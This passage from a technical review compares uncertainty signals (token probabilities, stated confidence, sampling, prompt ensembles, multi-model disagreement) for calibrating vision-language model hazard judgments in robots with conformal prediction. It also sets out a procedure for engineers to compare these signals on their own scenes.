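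One of KnowNo's kitchen tasks was to put a bowl in the microwave when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. The guarantee applies to the mixture of tasks as a whole, so the 15% of failures it permits could include every task with a metal bowl. Preventing that would take a separate threshold calibrated on the dangerous tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, so it doesn't cover the VLM's perception errors.

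Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, separate uncertainty about what the camera shows from uncertainty about the plan. For perception, they train a small classifier on the output of the VLM's image encoder and use one minus the probability of the true object as the conformal score. They then require a prediction set with one object and find the $\alpha$ that produces it, whereas the usual procedure fixes $\alpha$ and finds the set. If the two most likely objects have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, the cut-off is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. If 93% of the calibration scores are below 0.80, the perception score is 0.93. The robot looks again when the perception score is low.

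The conformal guarantee holds for an $\alpha$ chosen in advance, averaged over all images. It limits how often a judgment is both wrong and scored at least 0.93, but the system may be wrong on more than 7% of the images with a score of 0.93.

For the plan, the model answers whether its own instructions obey a list of rules, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to "Y". A program translates each calibration plan into a simple state machine, and a model checker tests whether that machine satisfies the formal rules. This replaces human labels, which is useful when an engineer can write down the rules, such as "Never carry liquid over electronics". But the calibration scores come only from plans that pass the check, so the threshold limits how often the system rejects a good plan, not how often it accepts a bad one. A hazard guarantee would need a threshold calibrated on plans that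 break the rules.

In tests on ground robots and in a driving simulator, looking again and fine-tuning the model on its more certain outputs reduced variability in the results by up to 40% and raised the rate at which the system met the task's rules by up to 5%. Those gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the conformal scores contributed.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoSMO*, consider a robot that keeps meeting new kinds of objects. Adding a label to its list changes every normalised probability, which would invalidate an old threshold. CoSMO instead uses the distance between the image's embedding (the list of numbers the encoder uses to represent it) and the embedding of each label's name. Adding labels doesn't change this distance. For each cell of its floor map, the robot keeps every label whose embedding distance is within the threshold and applies the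 largest safety distance among them. If a cell could be a sofa or a slippery bathtub, the robot uses the bathtub's larger safety distance.

To get one score per moment, the system takes the worst score among the nearby cells. It also adjusts the threshold as it goes, using labels that a stronger model supplies after a delay:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the threshold would have missed a true label and 0 otherwise, and a lower $\alpha_t$ gives larger sets. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so $\alpha_t$ stays level when one step in ten is a miss. This long-run miss rate doesn't depend on exchangeability, but it requires a steady supply of reliable labels, and the misses may cluster.

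| Method, 2,195 simulated episodes | Entered an object's safety zone | Reached the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Most likely label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| CoSMO | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Largest distance around every object | 8.9% | 8.7% |

CoSMO is safer than using the most likely label, but it succeeds less often. On a real four-legged robot, its sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, against a target of 90%, while the most likely label was right 58% of the time. The robot still entered a safety zone in 5 of 30 trials. If no label is within the threshold, the system adds no safety distance, so the least recognisable objects can get the smallest margin. This is questionable for hazards, and calling a person would be a more cautious default.

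### Using the spread across wordings

A prompt ensemble gives several scores for each answer, and averaging them discards the spread. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, build the spread into the score. They assume that each candidate answer has a stable underlying value, which every wording or model variant measures with some noise. If the underlying values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$ across candidates, and a candidate's observed value $f$ has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of its underlying value is

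$$\frac{\tau^2 f + \sigma^2 \mu}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, a log-odds of 2 shrinks to 1.6 if the noise variance is 0.25, and to 0.4 if it is 4. An answer that looks strong in one wording and weak in the others therefore loses most of its advantage. The final score is the r-value, roughly the smallest top fraction of candidates to which the answer belongs with enough certainty, so a low r-value means the answer is strong and stable. Calibration then proceeds as usual.

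Coverage holds for this score as for any other. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the noise, it gives smaller prediction sets on average than a single score or an averaged score. If the wordings all agree, it gives the same ranking as the averaged score. They tested it on image classification, VLM benchmarks and language models, but not on hazard judgments.

One version of the method avoids assumptions about the noise by counting how often a candidate ranks among the top $k$. For a yes/no hazard question, this reduces to counting votes, so ties occur again. The version with the formula above avoids this if the engineer has log-odds.

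The penalty can also go in the wrong direction. The method lowers an answer's score when the answer is unstable across wordings, which makes sense for removing wrong labels from a long list. But if the model detects a spill under only two of five wordings, "unsafe" is the unstable answer, and the penalty moves a real hazard's score closer to those of safe scenes. The threshold would have to loosen to keep the same catch rate, causing more false alarms. For such a model, adding the spread to the average probability of "unsafe" would work better than subtracting it. The engineer can check which applies by comparing the spread on labelled hazards with the spread on safe scenes.

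## Choosing a signal

All five signals give the same conformal guarantee, so the choice between them depends on how many false alarms each produces at the required catch rate and how long each judgment takes, not on calibration error. Two studies have run several scores through the same conformal procedure on VLM output, but they tested claims about pictures in general, not hazard judgments.

### Scores compared inside conformal prediction

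Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, had four VLMs describe 500 everyday photographs. They split each description into separate claims, and GPT-4o marked each claim right or wrong. A filter then removed every claim that scored below a threshold. They used 400 of the photographs to set the threshold for a chosen coverage, meaning the share of descriptions with no false claim left after filtering, and tested it on the other 100. They repeated this over 50 random splits.

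One study compared two kinds of score for a VLM's claim about an image. The internal scores used the VLM's token probabilities for the claim, computed with the image, without it, or as the ratio of the two. The external score was the similarity between the claim and the image, as measured by CLIP, a separate image-text model.

Every score reached the chosen coverage with every model, as the theory predicts, but the scores differed in how much text they kept. With LLaVA-1.5, the CLIP score removed fewer claims and left fewer descriptions empty than the internal scores did. With the other three models, its advantage was weak or absent. On scanned invoices at 60% coverage, scores from a small model built for documents kept about 10% more of the content than the VLM's own scores.

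Meeting the guarantee meant removing many true claims. At 90% coverage with the CLIP score, the filter caught 95% of LLaVA-1.5's false claims, but the reported figures imply that about two in three of the claims it removed were true. With GPT-4o-mini, which makes fewer mistakes, about 19 in 20 of the removed claims were true.

In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) found a better internal score, which they call the verification probability. They send each claim back to the same VLM with the picture, ask whether it is true, and take the normalised probability of "Yes", much like the second-query method that Srinivasan and colleagues tested. They compared this score with the CLIP score, the average token probability of the claim's words, and a hidden-state score, which measures how much the network's internal representation of the claim changes between its middle and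 late layers. They didn't test repeated sampling, stated confidence, rewording or several models.

The guarantee limits the expected share of false claims among those kept to 17%, and all four scores stayed within that limit. The table shows how often the filter had to remove every claim in a description of an everyday photograph.

| Model | CLIP similarity | Token probability of the claim | Hidden-state score | Verification probability |
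|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57% | 74% | 64% | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65% | 64% | 65% | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 51% | 64% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 53% | 61% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30% | 12% | 43% | 0% |

The AUROC for telling true claims from false ones was 0.70 to 0.82 for the verification probability and 0.49 to 0.63 for the other scores. Some of the gap in the table comes from looser filtering with the two Qwen models, where the verification probability caught 79–85% of false claims and the other scores caught 94–97%. The comparison is fairer on LLaVA-1.5, where all four scores caught 95–98%. There, the filter removed 1.4 true claims for every false one it caught with the verification probability, and 1.7 to 1.9 with the other scores. However, when LLaVA-1.5 described birds, cars and dogs in detail, the verification probability removed every claim from 78% of descriptions,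 compared with 61% for CLIP.

The verification probability and the weak token score are both calculated from token probabilities, so the gain comes from asking a yes/no question. A closed hazard question is already a yes/no question, so these results favour using the normalised probability of "unsafe" as the signal.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also flipped calibration labels at random to measure the effect of wrong labels. Flipping 5% raised the share of emptied descriptions from 25% to 54%, and flipping 15% raised it to 77%. Wrong labels would affect a hazard filter in a similar way. With 100 calibration hazards and a 90% target, the threshold is the tenth-lowest probability of "unsafe". If ten of those scenes are actually harmless and the model gives them almost no chance of being unsafe, the filter will flag nearly everything.

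### Evidence from hazards and robots

The study closest to hazard judgment concerns driving. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew a car's planned path on its camera image and had a VLM classify the path as safe or unsafe. A path counted as unsafe if following it in the simulator led to a collision within 2.5 seconds. They calibrated each label separately, with a 90% target, and tested on 15,321 frames from scenarios not used for calibration.

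One study compared the token probability with a classifier trained on the vision-language model's hidden state just before the answer, using 19,528 labelled frames. The full method also adapts the threshold to each scene by giving more weight to similar calibration scenes.

| Score and threshold | Unsafe frames flagged, Qwen3-VL-8B | Safe frames flagged, Qwen3-VL-8B | Unsafe frames flagged, Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Safe frames flagged, Cosmos-Reason2-8B |
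|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, fixed cut-off of 0.1 | 20.1% | 2.1% | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Token probability, adapted threshold | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Classifier, one threshold per label | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Classifier, adapted threshold | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The second row understates how useful the token probability is, because that filter caught 99% of unsafe frames, well above its target, and catching the last 10% of hazards means flagging many more safe frames. The first and third rows for Cosmos are the closest to a matched comparison. There the classifier caught slightly more unsafe frames, and its flag rate on safe frames was 7 points lower. This advantage is real but much smaller than the second row suggests. Qwen has no similarly matched rows.

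Even the best version flagged about half of all safe frames, so a robot with a good conformal guarantee can still be annoying. On new scenarios (third row), the classifier caught about 80% of unsafe frames against a target of 90%. Marques and colleagues note that frames from one drive are correlated, and the whole dataset comes from 30 scenarios.

A classifier of this kind is a sixth option for an engineer with open weights and thousands of labelled cases. Like any other signal, it needs testing on labelled hazards. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple linear readout of a VLM's last hidden state predicts the model's own safety verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. A classifier could therefore learn to predict the model's answer instead of whether the scene is dangerous. Training on recorded collisions, as Marques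 and colleagues did, reduces that risk.

Chowdhury and Au (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Failure Detection in Robotic Manipulation*, address the robot's decision more directly. They evaluated six VLMs on real manipulation recordings and propose having the VLM judge whether it can complete the task and, if not, pause and hand over to a person. They conclude in the abstract that well-calibrated VLMs know when to ask for help. The abstract doesn't specify a confidence signal or give calibration figures, so it doesn't help in choosing among the five signals.

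As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared all five signals on hazard judgments or on any robot data. Most robot studies use whichever signal their model's interface permits. Farooq and colleagues had open models and used only token probabilities, as did *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026). *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) sampled repeatedly because VLMs typically don't expose their probabilities. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) took five samples and had the robot fall back on a cautious default when the samples disagreed. It warns that the vote share is a heuristic, not a calibrated probability.

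### The five signals side by side

The evidence in this table comes from different models and tasks, so the figures in different rows are not comparable with each other.

| Signal | Access needed | Queries per judgment | Resolution of the score | Typical failure | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Log-probabilities | 1 | Practically continuous | Near-certain wrong answers, especially after a chain of reasoning | Best of four conformal scores on everyday photographs with all five models that Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested |
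| Stated confidence | Text | 1, or 2 with a separate turn | At most 101 values, and usually a few favourites | Stays high when the picture gets worse or the answer changes | Did worse than no signal on robot-arm images in the tests of Zheng and colleagues |
| Self-consistency sampling | Text | 10 or more | 11 values with ten samples | Repeats a stable mistake every time | AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 on questions about objects, from Mann and colleagues |
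| Prompt ensemble | Text, better with log-probabilities | 5 to 20 | Continuous if it averages probabilities, otherwise as coarse as voting | Some wordings change the question | Cut calibration error by 23–40% for one robot policy and hardly at all for three others, from Zollo and Zemel |
| Multi-model disagreement | Text from several models | 1 per model with log-probabilities, about 10 per model without | Coarse for votes, finer for averaged probabilities | Different models miss the same hazards | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91 on science and exam questions, from Yu and colleagues |

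If the interface returns log-probabilities, the normalised probability of "unsafe" from a closed question is the best default. It takes one query and produces almost no ties. It also gives the best results in conformal prediction, and it did better than stated confidence in the KnowLoop comparison on robot-arm images. Extra sampling doesn't reliably improve results enough to justify the added computation. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) found that methods based on repeated samples ranked answers slightly better than its own token-based score on some datasets, but required much more computation per answer. For spatial relations, an engineer with log-probabilities should also read the probability of the opposite relation, as RECAP does.

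If the interface returns only text, sampling ten answers is the better-supported choice, but it leaves too many ties for a conformal threshold. Asking for a confidence number with each answer can break these ties without extra queries. The program converts each pair to a probability of "unsafe", so "safe, 90" becomes 0.10. It then ranks scenes by vote share and breaks ties by the average of the ten probabilities. If the confidence numbers carry no information, this works like breaking ties at random. Nobody has tested this combination on hazards, so it belongs in the comparison below.

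Multi-model disagreement is most useful as a second opinion, because it can expose a mistake that one model always repeats.

### Time per judgment

A warning helps only if the robot can still stop. Farooq and colleagues count a warning as useful only if it arrives before the unsafe event by at least the sum of a reaction time, a braking time and a safety margin. The braking time is the speed $v$ divided by the deceleration $a$. If the hazard is a distance $d$ away and each query takes $t_q$ seconds, the number of queries that fit, one after another, is

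$$n \le \frac{d/v - (T_{\text{reaction}} + v/a + T_{\text{margin}})}{t_q}$$

Suppose the arm carries the cup at 0.25 metres per second toward the laptop, 1 metre away, so the cup arrives in 4 seconds. With 0.2 seconds to react, a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.3 seconds, stopping takes 1 second and leaves 3 seconds for querying the VLM. In the *HazardArena* tests, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 1.17 seconds per hazard query for a model with 3 billion parameters, 1.66 for 7 billion and 3.04 for 32 billion. The arm therefore has time for two queries to the smallest model, one to the middle one and none to the largest. Ten samples from the middle model would take almost 17 seconds.

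Running queries in parallel removes only part of the delay. A commercial service can process ten requests at once, but the robot must still wait for the slowest. On a single graphics card, a batch takes much longer than one query, as the OpenVLA-OFT timings showed. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which presents a lightweight failure detector for robot policies, reports that the rival detectors it timed, including some that sample the robot's next motion several times, are too slow for real-time use even on a high-end card.

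Most hazard judgments can be made before the arm moves. The danger of water near electronics doesn't change from one second to the next, so the robot can ask the model before it lifts the cup and store the answer. The geometric filter then runs at its own speed. The *HazardArena* safety layer likewise reuses each answer for dozens of control steps. The robot needs a new judgment when it picks up something else, an object appears, or an object changes state, for example when someone fills the cup.

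The number of objects still affects the total query time. With twelve objects on the table and one question per object, asking the middle model each question once takes 20 seconds in total, and sampling ten answers to each takes more than three minutes.

Brief hazards are harder to catch. *HomeSafe-Bench* found that hazard detection in household videos worked best at five frames per second, because lower rates missed short events and higher ones added noise. A query to the middle model takes 1.6 seconds, or eight frames at that rate, so if a hand reaches under the cup, a depth camera will have to stop the arm, whichever signal the engineer chose for the VLM.

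### A cheap signal first

Since the signals that need more compute matter only for some scenes, a robot can start with one that needs less. *HazardArena* suggests that a text-only judge could be a first step that takes very little compute. Without the picture, the judge caught unsafe cases well but flagged 30% of safe scenes with the 7-billion-parameter model and 25% with the 32-billion-parameter one. Adding the picture cut those rates to 15% and 14%. A robot could therefore compute text-only answers in advance for every pair of objects it is likely to meet, and check the camera image only for the pairs that the text judge flagged. This would miss hazards that only the picture reveals, such as a cracked glass.

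Slower signals are best used after a first check has flagged the scene. Once the arm has stopped, the system can take 17 seconds to draw ten samples, or call two other models, and let the arm resume if they judge the scene safe. Running these checks before every movement would slow the arm down even when nothing has been flagged.

Two stages give a hazard two chances to slip through, because the first can fail to flag it and the second can wrongly clear it. The engineer can calibrate each stage on the same hazards, with a miss rate of $\alpha_1$ for the first score and $\alpha_2$ for the second, computing both scores for every hazard. The robot stops for good only if both stages flag the scene, so

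$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{hazard}) \le \alpha_1 + \alpha_2$$

Two stages with a 5% miss rate each have a total miss rate of at most 10%. If the first stage flags 40% of safe scenes and the second clears three-quarters of those, 10% of safe scenes remain flagged. If the first stage takes one query and the second takes ten samples, a safe scene takes 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 queries on average, compared with 11 if both stages always run.

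Another design sends only the doubtful scenes to the second signal and merges the results into one score. Xu and colleagues did this for claims that an object was present in a picture, using zoomed-in crops as the second signal. When at most 10% of accepted claims could be false, a filter that used no crops could accept about 23% of claims. Checking five crops for every claim lowered this share to 19%, because many false claims looked plausible in at least one crop. Checking crops only for borderline claims, about two per claim on average, raised the share to 26%.

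The two cutoffs for borderline cases have to be chosen beforehand, for example a probability of "unsafe" between 0.01 and 0.5. Setting them from the calibration scores, such as by taking the middle third, breaks the proof because each calibration case would then influence its own treatment. The rule can otherwise be elaborate. The program can examine a scene, judge it, re-examine it and stop once its confidence is high enough, as long as it treats calibration cases and new scenes in exactly the same way.

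Any formula that merges signals must also be fixed before conformal calibration, a condition that Feliren and colleagues state for scores in general. An engineer can still learn the formula from separate labelled cases. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) trains a classification score that uses inputs such as an option's probability, its rank, its margin to the top option and its contribution to the entropy.

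### Running the comparison

No published study covers all five signals on hazards, so an engineer has to run the comparison on the robot's own scenes. The comparison takes a few hundred labelled scenes and an afternoon of computing.

1. Collect 200 hazardous and 200 safe scenes with the robot's camera, each from a separate arrangement of objects, over at least twenty sessions in different places or on different days. Make many of the safe scenes near-copies of hazardous ones, with a dry sponge in place of the cup. Keep the scenes on which annotators disagreed.
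2. Run every signal on every scene and store the raw replies. One reply can supply both the token probability and the stated confidence. Ten samples, four more wordings and two more models bring the total to 17 queries per scene, or 6,800 in all, which takes about three hours at 1.66 seconds each.
3. Convert each signal to a probability of "unsafe". Decide now how to treat an unreadable reply. Counting it as "unsafe" is the cautious choice, and the robot must then do the same.
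4. Split the sessions at random into two halves. Set each signal's threshold from the hazards in the first half only. With 100 hazards there, the threshold is the 91st smallest nonconformity score for 90% coverage and the 96th smallest for 95%.
5. Apply the thresholds to the second half, and record the share of hazards caught and the share of safe scenes flagged.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 500 random splits, using the same splits for every signal, and average the results.

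Marques and colleagues also kept all frames from a scenario on the same side of the split, which matters more than the number of repeats. If frames from one kitchen appear in both halves, the test measures how the filter performs in a kitchen it was fitted on.

A bootstrap gives a better interval for the false-alarm rate than the spread over the 500 splits, which isn't a valid interval because every split reuses the same 400 scenes. The program draws sessions at random with replacement until it has as many as in the original data, keeps copies of a session on the same side of each split, and reruns steps 4 to 6. It repeats this a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

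With 200 safe scenes, the intervals will be wide. A signal that flags 60 of them has a rate of 30%, with an interval at least as wide as 24% to 37%. One that flags 40 has a rate of 20%, with an interval at least as wide as 15% to 26%. These intervals overlap, but both signals were tested on the same scenes, so the engineer should look at the scenes on which they differ. If the first signal alone flagged 30 scenes and the second alone flagged 10, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times. The bootstrap can directly give an interval for the difference between the rates.

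The share of hazards caught is a check on the procedure. With 100 hazards in each half, a valid filter with a 90% target will catch between about 83 and 96 in nine splits out of ten, and the average over many splits should be close to 90. An average well above 90 usually means that the signal has tied values, and comparing its false-alarm rate with those of other signals then requires breaking the ties at random. An average well below 90 means that sessions differ from each other, as the driving scenarios did, and that the robot needs calibration hazards from more places.

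Signals can rank differently at the two coverage levels. One signal might flag 20% of safe scenes at 90% coverage and 60% at 95%, while another flags 35% and 40%. The engineer should compare signals at the coverage level the robot needs and, among those whose results are statistically indistinguishable, choose the one that needs the fewest queries.

The final threshold should come from new hazards, about 100 if the budget allows, rather than the 200 used to choose the signal. Part of the best signal's lead over the other four on those 200 is due to luck, and the same luck would affect a threshold set on them.
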